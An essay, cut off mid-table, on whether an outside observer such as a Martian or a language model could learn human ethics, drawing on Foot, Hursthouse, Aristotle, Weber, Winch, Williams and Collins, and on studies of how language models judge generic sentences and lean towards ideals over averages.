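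Human beings can also act for reasons, which gives us something else to evaluate. Hursthouse argues that reason changes how the four ends apply but doesn't add a fifth, such as contemplation or preparing the soul for an afterlife. Wolves of the same kind raise their young in much the same way, whereas people do it in many ways and can question all of them. Hursthouse concludes that humans characteristically live in a rational way, which she defines as "any way that we can rightly see as good". When she evaluates someone as a human being, she considers only what reason and choice can shape, not digestion or eyesight.

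The scheme can count against a proposed virtue. Hursthouse considers an impersonal benevolence that gives a stranger's child the same weight as one's own. Anyone who recommends it has to make it plausible that people with this trait could still form the attachments that let children grow up safely and most adults enjoy their lives. Whether they could depends partly on what human beings are like, which an outside observer could help to find out.

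A non-human inquirer could apply the whole scheme to wolves, but to apply it to human beings it would sometimes need to settle ethical questions first. Honesty is an example. Hursthouse thinks honesty serves us well because lies destroy the trust that friendship needs, other people eventually find liars out, and an honest person does not have to keep track of her stories. An immoralist answers that a practised liar can fool most people most of the time, and that true friendship is a myth.

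Hursthouse says that we do not learn such truths by "observation or statistical analysis". This is hard to accept for the claim that liars are found out, since a Martian could count how many lies are discovered. She is more convincing about friendship. The Martian might observe that a swindler has dined with the same six people every week for thirty years. But to say whether they are his friends, it would have to decide what friendship requires, and Hursthouse and the immoralist disagree about that. The word "rightly" in her definition of a rational way raises the same problem for every trait.

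An outsider could use Hursthouse's four ends to reject traits that shorten lives, break up families and make everyone miserable. Several very different characters would probably pass, and the ends alone would not rank them. Christopher Gowans objects that applying the ends directly as a test would not give us anything like our morality. Settegast replies that Hursthouse never meant them to replace ethical judgment. Hursthouse agrees with McDowell that we can validate the virtues only from within the outlook we were raised with.

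David Copp and David Sobel ask why a creature that reasons should serve these four ends rather than others, which is a more general form of the wolf's question. On Settegast's interpretation, the ends are part of what makes ethical argument intelligible. If someone praised a trait that did nothing for anyone's safety, children, pleasure or company, we would struggle to see what he was praising. This explains why people arguing about virtue keep coming back to such things. A Martian could also follow those arguments if it were a social animal with feelings, because it would then have its own versions of the four ends. Someone who has lost interest in ethical argument gets no new reason to return to it, but Hursthouse did not set out to provide one.

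Bernard Williams doubted that the four ends fit together in human beings. He thought that evolution had assembled us from powers and instincts with no overall design, and he saw little sign in history of a way of life in which they work in harmony. Hursthouse answers that we can't read history without relying on our ethical beliefs, so history can't settle the matter. She adds that if flourishing were impossible for us, there would be no point in thinking about how to live. But a person whose needs conflict still has good reason to look for the least bad arrangement, and wanting a better one is no evidence that it exists. A Martian with nothing at stake might judge Williams's claim more dispassionately than either philosopher.

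### Groundless confidence

Thompson thinks McDowell misread Foot and that she never tried to justify ethics from outside, though he admits she often writes as if she were doing so. Her theory, as he reads it, allows that Callicles might be right about some other intelligent species, if the idea of such a species makes sense. A proof that every reasoning creature must care about justice would rule that out.

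Thompson concludes that our confidence in justice must, at a certain level, be "groundless". We can still give reasons for particular acts. The just debtor pays because she owes the money, and she can explain how Sam came to lend it. But if someone asks why owing it should matter to her, she may have nothing more basic to offer. Thompson compares this with Kant's "fact of reason". Kant thought we are simply aware that the moral law binds us and do not derive its authority from anything prior to it.

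Thompson adds that the same would be true of a species for which Callicles was right. Its members would treat the advantage of the strong as a reason, which would help to make it one, and they would presumably be as confident as we are. So a person who wonders whether Callicles was right about humans cannot find out from how sure she feels.

Jessy Jordan objects that the appeal to groundless confidence leaves a gap in justification. People come to doubt what they learned as children, and sometimes they should. If nobody can give reasons for the basic convictions, a person with sensible doubts has no better grounds for them than a person with foolish ones.

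If McDowell and Thompson are right, no one can prove that people should be just, so humans have no advantage over Martians in this respect. An outsider might still know that people should be just, in the same way that most of us know the world existed a hundred years ago but could not prove it to a sceptic who rejected all our evidence. Even an outsider who did not know that people should be just might correct them on particular points, as a reader who knows no Greek can notice when a translator contradicts himself.

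### Aristotle's five steps

Jordan proposes to fill the gap with Aristotle's method of sifting reputable opinions. It offers a kind of justification that falls short of proof but asks for more than confidence. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* Aristotle proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Collect the reputable opinions on a question, meaning those that everyone, most people or the wise accept.
2. Set out the puzzles that arise where these opinions conflict.
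3. Look for a solution that preserves as many of them as possible, or at least the most authoritative.
4. Explain why the opinions that have to go seemed true.
5. Test the result against experience of life.

Aristotle's discussion of weakness of will is a good example. Most people think that desire sometimes makes us do what we know to be wrong. Socrates denied this, arguing that someone who really knew better would act better. Aristotle answers that a person in the grip of desire knows better only in the way that a drunk man reciting verses knows what they say. Most people are therefore right that such a person knows better in a sense, and Socrates is right that the knowledge is not fully active. Each side can also see why the other found its view convincing.

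A Martian could do all of this. It could collect opinions by asking people, learn who has a reputation for wisdom by noticing whom they consult and quote, find contradictions, and propose ways to remove them. A language model would have an easier start, since so many reputable opinions are in print.

The fifth step is different. Near the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a happy person needs only moderate possessions, and cites two wise men who agreed, Solon and Anaxagoras. He gives their opinion some weight, but says that in practical matters we have to judge by how people actually live, and treat any theory that clashes with that as mere words. He also thought that young people get little from lectures on this subject because they have not yet done much living, so by his standard even a clever student of eighteen is something of an outsider.

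### Experience at second hand

Reports of other people's experience may be able to take the place of one's own. Aristotle himself had to rely on them. Nobody can spend one lifetime married and another in a monastery and then compare them. A woman choosing between the two will talk to wives and nuns, and even in old age she will know one of those lives mainly from what others have told her. If the fifth step required first-hand experience of everything it tested, no human being could complete it either.

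A sceptic about outsiders can answer that experience supplies information and also trains the judgment we use to assess what other people tell us. When the two traders are old, the one who kept the extra money might say that he has never regretted it, and the one who returned hers might say that she would do it again. The Martian can record both statements, but a person who has sometimes cheated and sometimes been honest may also hear something forced in the man's cheerfulness, or remember talking that way about something she was ashamed of.

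But she may also be wrong about him. Her memories reflect the outlook she was brought up in, and a human who shared the man's outlook would hear nothing forced. She could check her impression by asking what he told his wife, or whether he kept the money secret, and the Martian could ask those questions too. An observer can therefore carry out much of the fifth step using reports. This is safer where many independent people agree, and less safe where the test depends on hearing what a speaker leaves out. Such an observer should hold its conclusions less firmly than an experienced and fair-minded participant would, but it need not suspend judgment.

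### Is the method too conservative?

A method that starts from reputable opinions seems likely to end up endorsing them. Some of Foot's allies are content with this, to a degree. Hähnel (2024), in *Aristotelian Naturalism and the Imperfect Project of Normalizing Ethics*, describes an "ethics of normality" that ultimately leaves things as they are and favors caution about projects to improve human nature. He insists that it allows for moral progress. But whether we should want an ethics to leave things as they are depends on what they are like, and Aristotle's Athens had slavery.

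Jordan denies that the method has to protect established opinion. His best support is that the method makes people look for conflicts among their opinions, and that the wise often disagree with the majority. Aristotle's treatment of slavery is the hardest test, because he followed much of the procedure and got the wrong answer. He records in the *Politics* that some people thought slavery contrary to nature and therefore unjust. He took the question seriously but concluded that some human beings are slaves by nature, because they lack the power to deliberate.

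Aristotle could have seen that this was a poor defence of slavery in Athens without changing his method. Pasion, who died a few years before Aristotle first came to the city, had learned banking there as a slave. He won his freedom, took over the bank, and became a rich man and an Athenian citizen. Many slaves ran workshops or kept accounts, which required deliberation every day. If Aristotle had tested his conclusion against their lives, or asked them for their opinions, he would have had good reason to abandon it.

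A Martian visitor could have pointed out a flaw in Aristotle's defense of slavery. His argument required slaves to lack a power that he could see them using. The Martian would have had no interest in defending slavery, because it owned no slaves, and no habit of leaving slaves out when it asked people what they thought. Even if it did not know that slavery was unjust, it could have corrected one of the wisest people in the city on this point. Aristotle could have replied by looking for some other difference between slaves and masters, and the Martian could have checked whether that difference existed too.

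## Can an observer understand a way of life without sharing it?

To correct Aristotle about slavery, the Martian had to notice that many Athenian slaves kept accounts. It would have seen a man pressing marks into a wax tablet. The marks were accounts because they recorded what one person owed another, and the Martian could not have learned that by watching his hand move. Historians and anthropologists face a milder form of this difficulty whenever they study people unlike themselves, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about how an outsider can overcome it.

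### Caesar and the woodcutter

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) thought the study of human beings needs its own method. We explain nature, he wrote, but we understand mental life. His word for understanding, *Verstehen*, became the technical term for grasping an action through its meaning for the person who does it. In his later work, Dilthey described how historians work back from an expression, such as a letter or a law, to the experience behind it. He added that interpretation would be impossible if other people's expressions were wholly alien to us, and unnecessary if nothing in them were. Historians can draw on their own experience of fear and ambition, but a Martian may have felt neither.

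The sociologist Max Weber thought an observer could understand other people without reliving their experience, though reliving it would make the understanding more certain. He held that nobody needs to have been Caesar to understand Caesar. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he considers a man chopping wood. Anyone can see what the man is doing, but an observer who wants to know why must find out whether he is earning a wage, stocking his own fireplace or working off a rage. Weber treated each answer as a hypothesis to test against the facts, however obvious it seemed. He admitted that when people's ultimate values are very far from our own, we may have to settle for grasping them intellectually.

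In 1954 the American linguist Kenneth Pike introduced the terms "etic", for descriptions that use the observer's categories, and "emic", for descriptions that use the insiders' categories. English speakers release a puff of air after the "p" in "pin" but not after the "p" in "spin". They rarely notice, because no two English words differ only in that puff. In Hindi the puff distinguishes *phal*, a fruit, from *pal*, a moment. An etic description records the puff in both languages, while an emic description treats the two sounds as one in English and as two in Hindi. Pike applied the distinction to behaviour in general. An etic description of what the Athenian slave produced is "marks in wax", and an emic description is "an account".

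Pike expected outsiders to begin with etic descriptions and work towards emic ones. An emic description describes how insiders classify things, but an outsider can write it. For example, a foreign linguist can say which English sounds carry a puff of air, although most English speakers could not.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz drew a similar lesson from Bronisław Malinowski's field diary. Malinowski had taught his profession to grasp "the native's point of view", and many readers assumed that he had an unusual gift for sympathy. The diary, which his widow published in 1967, caused a scandal because it showed that he often disliked the people he lived among. Geertz argued in *"From the Native's Point of View"* (1974) that ethnographers must therefore understand people by some means other than fellow feeling. He compared this understanding to catching an allusion or getting a joke, and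 wrote elsewhere that he was trying neither to become a native nor to mimic one. He thought an ethnography of witchcraft should not read as if it were written by a witch or by a geometer.

The comparison with jokes is good, but it also suggests a limit. A person can understand a joke without finding it funny, though it is less clear that someone who had never found anything funny could do so.

### The poison oracle

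The British philosopher Peter Winch argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that an observer cannot identify a social action without knowing the rules its agents follow. A chess player who moves a bishop straight forward has made a mistake because the move breaks a rule. A rolling stone follows no rules, so it cannot make mistakes. Rules also determine what counts as doing the same thing again, so an observer who did not know the rules of chess would see only pieces of wood changing places.

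The sociologist Harry Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, credits Winch with showing that people's actions and their concepts are two aspects of the same thing. He recalls Winch's example that we cannot understand what surgeons do without the idea of a germ. A Martian that lacked the idea might mistake their hand-scrubbing for a religious rite. Winch did allow observers to use terms that insiders lack. An economist may speak of "liquidity preference", which few shopkeepers have heard of, as long as she can explain it through things shopkeepers do think about, such as money and risk.

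Winch applied this view to the Azande of central Africa in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964). The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had lived among them in the late 1920s. When a Zande man suspected a neighbour of bewitching him, he could consult the poison oracle. An operator gave poison to a chicken and told the oracle to kill it if the neighbour was guilty. He then gave poison to a second chicken with the opposite instruction, and the verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived. If the results conflicted or events proved the verdict wrong, the Azande might say that the poison was bad, that someone had broken a taboo, or that witchcraft had interfered.

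The Azande also believed that sons inherit witchcraft from their fathers. A European might infer that if one man is proven to be a witch, every man in his clan is a witch, but the Azande did not draw this conclusion and showed little interest in it. Evans-Pritchard thought they were mistaken about reality. Winch replied that the European who pressed the contradiction was mistaken, because he was treating Zande beliefs as a scientific theory. Winch saw Zande magic as partly a way of coming to terms with misfortune and with resentment between neighbours.

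Alasdair MacIntyre answered Winch in a 1967 paper also called *The Idea of a Social Science*. Suppose a Zande says that there are witches and a modern sceptic says that there are none. If the sceptic is not denying what the Zande asserts, we have mistranslated one of them. So an observer who understands the Zande's claim understands a claim that could be false. This seems right, and it fits the case, since a man about to accuse his neighbour wants to know whether the neighbour did it. But MacIntyre's reply does not refute Winch's main point, because an observer who did not know the rules of the oracle would still see only a man poisoning chickens.

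Evans-Pritchard did not believe in witches, but he knew the rules well enough to live by them. He kept a supply of the poison for his household and neighbours, settled their affairs by consulting the oracle, and reported that this was as satisfactory a way of running a home as any other he knew.

### "Cruel" and "chaste"

Calling a woman a witch states a belief about her, but calling someone cruel also condemns him. Bernard Williams called concepts like cruelty "thick" because they both describe and evaluate, whereas "good" and "wrong" describe little. Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, thought we could separate the description from the evaluation. If so, a non-human observer could learn the descriptive part of "cruel" and apply it to new cases as accurately as anyone, without sharing the condemnation.

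In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell doubted that an observer could learn to apply a concept like cruelty from a purely descriptive list of cases. Reading out a classmate's love letter, leaving a dog in a hot car and refusing for weeks to speak to a child can all be cruel, while a dentist may cause more pain than any of these without being cruel. If we set aside what is bad about the cruel acts, they may have nothing in common that the dentist's drilling lacks. If so, the observer would have no way to extend the list to the next case. McDowell said that the observer need not share the community's attitude, but must at least try to make sense of it.

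In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams describes an observer who understands a way of life without sharing it. An anthropologist might, for example, spend a year in a village that prizes chastity, an ideal she thinks oppressive. By the end, when the villagers discuss whether a widow may dine alone with her brother-in-law, she can predict what they will decide, because she has come to see what they fear for their households and what they admire in a woman who protects hers. On Williams's account, she has to grasp the point of the concept in imagination, and could not learn it merely as an odd way of sorting neutral facts. She will report that the villagers would call the dinner unchaste, but will not call it unchaste herself.

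McDowell and Williams therefore agree that an outsider can apply a thick concept without endorsing it, provided she has some grasp of why it matters. The anthropologist can draw on her own jealousy and family loyalty. A Martian that reproduced by releasing spores might have no similar feelings, although it could perhaps start from some other kind of trust that Martians value and fear losing.

One can also question McDowell's claim that an observer could not identify new cases without grasping the point. People can recognise someone in different photographs without being able to say what the photographs have in common. An observer with enough examples of cruelty might likewise learn to recognise new ones, though it would probably fail most often on cases unlike any it had met. How far such learning can go is partly an empirical question.

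### Passing for an insider

Collins has studied a similar question. He has spent more than forty years among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time, without building their apparatus or doing their calculations. By the late 1990s he found he could talk fluently with them about technical matters. He calls this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to practise it.

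*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO gravitational-wave project. Barish maintained that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already reduced noise to the level the project needed. The full detector would be a hundred times longer, and he expected the extra length to provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the full detector would need in order to have enough light. It had not, so Collins asked whether adding it could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could, though he thought this would be a technical nuisance and not a fundamental obstacle. Collins could not have built the detector himself, but he had found a relevant objection to the plans for it.

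Collins and his colleagues tested this sort of fluency by adapting the imitation game, from which Alan Turing developed his test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and answers honestly and one who pretends to belong. If judges cannot tell them apart, the pretender can talk like a member.

In *Scientists Know Better Than You*, a Scientific American interview, Collins explained why he began with colour-blind people. Although they lack normal colour vision, they have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, so he expected them to pass as people who see it normally, and they did. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it, also lack the experience they were asked to describe, but most have heard little talk about it because few people have it, and they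 failed to pass. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, concluded that judges could not distinguish practitioners from people who were well socialised in the practitioners' language, but could identify people who were not.

A later game with blind people had a similar result. According to Collins, blind people passed as sighted 86 per cent of the time, and sighted people passed as blind 13 per cent of the time. In a separate test, Collins and a physicist answered seven questions set by another physicist. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist.

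These tests were small, and the rules of the last one helped Collins. That test excluded mathematical questions, nobody asked about his doctoral supervisor, and editors removed obvious signs of personal style. On another occasion, he used his knowledge of physics to work out some principles of data analysis. He got into a heated argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

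In *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021), Arsal, Suss and colleagues asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a busy road, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant, pretending to see, described watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a turning driver. Sighted judges identified the genuine accounts of seeing more often than chance, though the researchers had predicted they could only guess. Blind judges were better than sighted ones at catching sighted people who pretended to be blind. Sighted professionals who teach blind people to get around, with an average of 13 years' experience, did not do significantly better at this than other sighted judges.

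The 221 judges were right in only about 59 per cent of their decisions, but unlike Collins's judges, they could not ask questions. The study suggests that a lifetime of conversation can bring someone close to talking like an insider, though her speech may still show small signs of what she has not experienced.

### The lion and the chair

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Collins offered an explanation in a 1996 review, which he and Evans quote. Lions' knees don't bend like ours, so a community of talking lions would not have our idea of a chair. But a single lion cub able to converse, brought up among humans, would learn to talk about chairs as we do. Collins (2004) makes the general point in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a language depends on the bodies of the people who speak it, but an individual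 can learn it without having that kind of body.

Collins's best human case is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was almost totally disabled from birth but, Sacks reported, spoke fluently. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Evan Selinger answered that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back. Collins finds it more striking that she needed so little of one. Her case gives some reason to think that a Martian, which has a body of some kind, could understand human life, but it is weaker evidence about a language model, which has no body.

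Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone who has only talked with practitioners could, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test that involves language alone. They did not really believe this when they began testing blind people, and were surprised when they couldn't find where it failed. They now think the hypothesis needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

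Collins and Evans also suspect that an outsider's fluency would fade or become distorted without regular contact with people who engage in the practice. A Martian living in a human town could keep its understanding of "cruel" up to date by talking with the neighbours. But a school on Mars that taught human ethics from the same recordings for three hundred years might slowly turn "cruel" into a different concept without anyone there noticing.

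### What Collins says about language models

In 2016 Collins wrote that fluent speech was still far off for computers. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) acknowledged a startling improvement but argued that learning from the internet is not the same as socialisation. Children acquire language and their first moral understanding together, in the family, whereas a language model acquires language first and people then try to correct its conduct.

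Collins traced the model's fabrications to this difference. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not seem to exist, and two had titles adapted from other authors' work. He concluded that ChatGPT did not know the difference between truth and falsehood. One early chatbot is weak evidence for that conclusion, and such errors could simply come from poor recall of book titles. Collins allowed that later systems might gain an equivalent of early socialisation if they learned to understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

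Collins and Thorne (2026) make a better argument in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, based on what experts say to one another but do not write down. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked their methods. One reader called it professionally done, but the physicists all decided to ignore it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style reminded them of cranks. Physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking with other physicists, in groups that do not include language models.

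Collins and Thorne give a second example from the early days of a type of laser. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram put a heavy component on the bench, and their lasers failed because the wire to the component was too long. Others who had talked with a successful group mounted the component upside down above the laser, as that group did. This kept the wire short, but the explanation was not published until later.

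Some moral judgments are also shared in conversation and never written down. Relatives at a funeral, for example, may agree in the kitchen that one brother's apology was an insult. Models have not had access to such conversations so far, but Collins and Thorne can imagine placing one in a group of experts to listen. They add that the listening would need structure, since a physicist learns general physics before joining a specialist group.

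One claim in Collins and Thorne's paper is now out of date. They wrote that language models could match a doctoral student at searching the literature but not at original thought, and the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP appeared later the same year. They did expect machines to contribute to sciences where experts no longer dispute the procedures, but were most doubtful about fields where judgments vary with moral codes and social context.

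### Are the insiders right?

An observer could have all the fluency that Collins describes and still not know how people should live. He defines expertise as fluency, which does not require true beliefs, so someone can be as much an expert in astrology as in astronomy. In the imitation game, likewise, a judge looks for the answer a member of the group would give, so a pretender who gave a wiser answer than any member would fail.

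Suppose one Martian grows up among honest traders and another among followers of Thrasymachus. The first learns to explain why a trader must return extra money, and the second why only a fool would. Each could pass an imitation game in its own town and would understand what its neighbours value. But if Foot is right, only the first would have learned how a human being should act.

With some values, an observer who understands why people hold them has nothing further to learn. Mac Cumhaill, in *Depicting Human Form*, discusses an example from Foot's 1972 paper *Morality and Art*. Tibetans put rancid yak's butter in their tea and say that it tastes good. Foot thought it would be ridiculous to call them mistaken, and we can grant that what they say is true without giving up any opinion of our own. We cannot do the same when someone says it is right to do something we think is wrong. Once an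 observer fully understood why Tibetans like the tea, only its effects on their health would be left to learn about whether it is good for them to drink. But the observer could fully understand why Aristotle's neighbours accepted slavery and still have to ask whether they should have.

Weber thought no empirical science could answer that second question. People could learn from science what they wanted and what they would have to give up to get it, but not what they ought to do. Foot has to reject this division, at least in part, because she holds that how humans should live is a fact about the kind of living thing they are. But she can agree that learning to talk as the locals do is not enough to discover that fact.

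Understanding the insiders still helps an observer judge them, because people's reasons often include claims the observer can check. The villagers may say that a widow who dines with her brother-in-law will set the family quarrelling, and the anthropologist can find out whether such dinners have led to quarrels. If they have not, the villagers would recognise this as a reason against the rule. If they have, she will need to decide whether keeping the peace justifies the burden on the widow, and she could begin by asking the widow.

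## Can a language model learn norms from text?

An anthropologist can question the people she studies, but a language model learned most of what it can tell us about them from existing text. Much of that text consists of generics, which are general sentences with no stated quantity. Examples include "Tigers have stripes," "Friends keep secrets," and the natural-historical judgments in a field guide. *MGen* (2025), a dataset, contains millions of generics in their original contexts. To learn from generics how humans should live, a model would have to distinguish those that state a norm from those that report what people happen to do, and the grammar does not mark the difference.

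### Mosquitoes and paperbacks

People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do, and reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie uses cases like these to show that our judgments of generics do not follow percentages. People also say that ticks carry Lyme disease and mosquitoes carry West Nile virus, although most do not. Leslie says that over 80 per cent of books are paperbacks and one per cent of ticks carry Lyme disease. *Generic comparisons*, a post on the blog Language Log, cites a study that found the disease in 14 per cent of ticks. It also reports that at most 3.55 mosquitoes in a thousand were infected at the centre of one West Nile virus epidemic.

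Leslie proposes that whether we accept a generic also depends on the property it describes. Some properties are characteristic of a kind, such as how it reproduces, how it nurtures its young, or the features by which we recognise it. We accept "Ducks lay eggs" for this reason, although drakes don't lay eggs. Other properties are striking, meaning dangerous or appalling, and we accept a generic about them after only a few cases. Being a paperback is neither characteristic of books nor striking.

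Some psychologists think a subtler kind of statistics would do. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, describe a rule that Ryu and colleagues fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

*A* is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 to 3. *P* is how likely they think a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. *C* is how likely they think something with the property is to belong to the kind, from −3 to 3. Suppose people give mosquitoes a *P* of only 10 for carrying malaria but are certain that an insect with malaria is a mosquito, which makes *C* 3. The rule then gives an *A* of about 1.8, which is clear acceptance.

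But a paperback is certainly a book. If *P* is 80 and *C* is 3, the rule gives about 2.5, so people should like "books are paperbacks" even better. Instead they reject it. They also reject "Canadians are right-handed" and "humans are over three years old", though these are true of most Canadians and nearly all humans. Leslie's idea of a characteristic property handles these cases better, but it doesn't explain what makes a property characteristic. Foot and Thompson would say that a characteristic property has a place in how the kind lives, an answer that works better for ducks than for books.

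### One sentence, three uses

Generics can also state norms. Knobe (2024), in *In What Sense are Generics Normative?*, imagines someone who sees a teacher insulting a struggling student and tells her, "A teacher tries to help her students." The speaker is holding the teacher to an ideal, not reporting what teachers tend to do, though Knobe finds it puzzling exactly what sort of norm this is.

"Parents care for their children" can be a statistical, characteristic or normative generic. It is statistical when a social worker uses it to estimate how many families in a town need a visit. It is characteristic when a zoologist uses it to compare humans with turtles, which leave their eggs in the sand. It is normative when a grandmother says it to her son after finding that he has left his daughter alone overnight. We can tell these uses apart by what would count as an answer. Survey figures, for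 example, would be a good answer to the social worker but not to the grandmother.

In *Philosophers care about the truth*, Lemeire discusses why some generics have both a descriptive and a normative reading. Leslie had suggested that words such as "philosopher" have two senses, one for people who fit the description and one for people who live up to the role. Lemeire objects that the normative reading disappears when we add a quantity. "Most philosophers care about the truth" is only descriptive, even though it contains the same word. The grandmother's reproach would likewise disappear if she said "most parents". Lemeire concludes that the normative reading comes from the generic form. On his account, we use a generic to say what makes a category a kind, and we can sort people into kinds in more than one way, for instance by what they do or by the role they are supposed to fill.

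He also observes that "tigers are striped" cannot ordinarily be read to mean that tigers *ought* to be striped. This seems to be a problem for Foot, who thinks that tigers and parents are subject to norms of the same general kind. She can reply that calling an animal defective does not mean giving it orders. But then something else must give the grandmother's remark its force, and Lemeire's theory suggests that it is the social role of a parent. A model that learned from such remarks might be learning about that role and not about the human life form. Foot's best answer, which follows Anscombe's about promises, is that people have the role because children need somebody to fill it.

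Normative generics can also express bad norms. Lemeire lists "boys don't cry" among his objectionable examples. This generic has the same form as "friends keep secrets", and both will appear many times in a model's training text.

### What people call normal

The way people use the word "normal" makes it an unreliable guide to what is common. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe divided 92 people into three groups and asked them about 20 topics. One group guessed the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the third gave the normal amount.

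| Subject | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television in a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Percentage of middle-school students whom others bully | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |

For 14 of the 20 subjects, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about a third expected by chance. The effect is uneven, since the participants' normal amount for bullying was almost the same as their average.

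In another study, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a stagnar. They showed 302 people a hundred stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade for how well each one hunted. Some participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, and their answers depended on both the average length and the best length. Others adjusted it to show an average stagnar, and their answers did not move towards the best length. So people can judge the average separately when asked, but their idea of what is normal combines the average with the ideal. The effect was modest, as the two lengths together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in what people called normal.

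This mixture is not natural goodness, since nobody thinks that a sound human being tells eight lies a week. But the experiments do show that a reader who took "normal" in human writing to mean what people usually do would underestimate how much people lie, and one who took it to mean what people ideally do would set too low a standard.

### How models judge generics

Abassy and colleagues tested twelve language models on 84 sentences that people had already rated and on 732 generics from ordinary writing. Six were small models that anyone can download. The others included GPT-4.1 and two models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The researchers asked each model how acceptable a sentence was, how common the property was, how well the property picked out the kind, and whether the property was characteristic or striking.

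The models' ratings broadly followed Ryu's rule, though less clearly than people's. On sentences that attribute a property to a kind, the two statistical factors explained 55 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, but only 3 to 24 per cent for most of the larger and reasoning models. Adding the characteristic and striking ratings raised the figure for these models to between 33 and 50 per cent. Nearly all of the models rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians, and most of the larger ones rejected the sentence "Canadians are right-handed", as people do. Whether a property was striking made almost no difference, although the models correctly rated carrying malaria as striking.

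The researchers also changed the internal states of the six small models. They found a direction in those states associated with high ratings for being characteristic, and pushed the states along it while the model processed a question about acceptability. On the seven-point scale, a standard push raised the acceptability rating by 0.18 in one model and by up to 1.52 in the others. A push of the same size in a random direction changed the rating by at most 0.11. This is better evidence than the ratings alone that the models draw on something like Leslie's distinction.

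The best single predictor of a model's rating was whether the model classified the sentence as factually true. This result is of limited use because it leaves open what makes a generic true, which is what we wanted to know. "Ducks lay eggs" may appear so often in the training text that a model can classify it as true without any understanding of ducks.

Earlier systems did worse. Abassy and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which models treated generics as universal claims and had trouble with exceptions. People make the first mistake too, and often agree that all ducks lay eggs. In another study from 2024, models could take account of an exception much as people do, but often changed their judgments when the added example was irrelevant or even supported the generic. Another found that models mostly failed to separate characteristic properties from merely common ones when both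 were equally frequent. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the 2026 results suggest that the last failure was not permanent. But Abassy and colleagues presented every sentence without context, left generics about social groups to later work, and did not test whether a model can tell the grandmother's use of a sentence from the zoologist's.

### A pull towards the ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, argue that language models mix the average with the ideal as people do. They told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called glubbing and listed the hours that a hundred people spent on it, with a grade beside each. The hours averaged about 45. They then asked GPT-4 to pick a sample number of hours. Its answers averaged 44.95 when the best grades went to the middle of the range, 46.7 when they went to people who glubbed more, and 36.5 when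 they went to people who glubbed less. In every version GPT-4 gave the correct average when asked, so it had not misread the list.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 about 500 real subjects, such as watching television, requesting the average, the ideal and a plain figure for each in separate conversations. The plain figure fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the 444 subjects they could score, or 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They also asked GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate recovery times from 35 lists of symptoms. For 26 of the lists, its estimate leaned from the average towards the ideal, which was usually a quicker recovery. A hospital that relied on these estimates might send patients home too soon.

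There are reasons to read these results cautiously. The plain figures came from questions of the form "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" This is a generic turned into a question, and a human might also answer it with what is normal. The glubbing test avoids this problem but has another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when such models should choose evenly among several options, they give the same one more than 94 per cent of the time. If GPT-4 behaved similarly, its hundred answers about glubbing are better evidence of which number it gives most often than of a shift in a whole distribution.

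Sivaprasad and colleagues also say that the models' ideals do not match people's, citing a correlation of −0.02 between GPT-4 and people. But the figures they correlated measure how far each answer moved from the average towards the respondent's own ideal. Two respondents with identical ideals could move towards them on different subjects, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 has strange ideals. All the models in the study, which included Claude 3, Mixtral and the Llama 2 and 3 families, are out of date. The pull towards an ideal grew stronger in larger models, so there is no reason to assume it has gone away, but someone would have to repeat the tests to find out.

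### Predicting text and pleasing raters

A language model is trained in two stages, which teach it different things. In the first, it learns to predict human writing, including the speeches of both Thrasymachus and Socrates, and what a negligent father and the judge say to each other in court. Developers call the result a base model. In the second, they train it further on answers that people approve of.

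Sivaprasad and colleagues tested five Llama models before and after this further training. Each figure is the percentage of subjects on which the model's answer fell on the ideal side of its average.

| Model | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61.3 | 64.2 |
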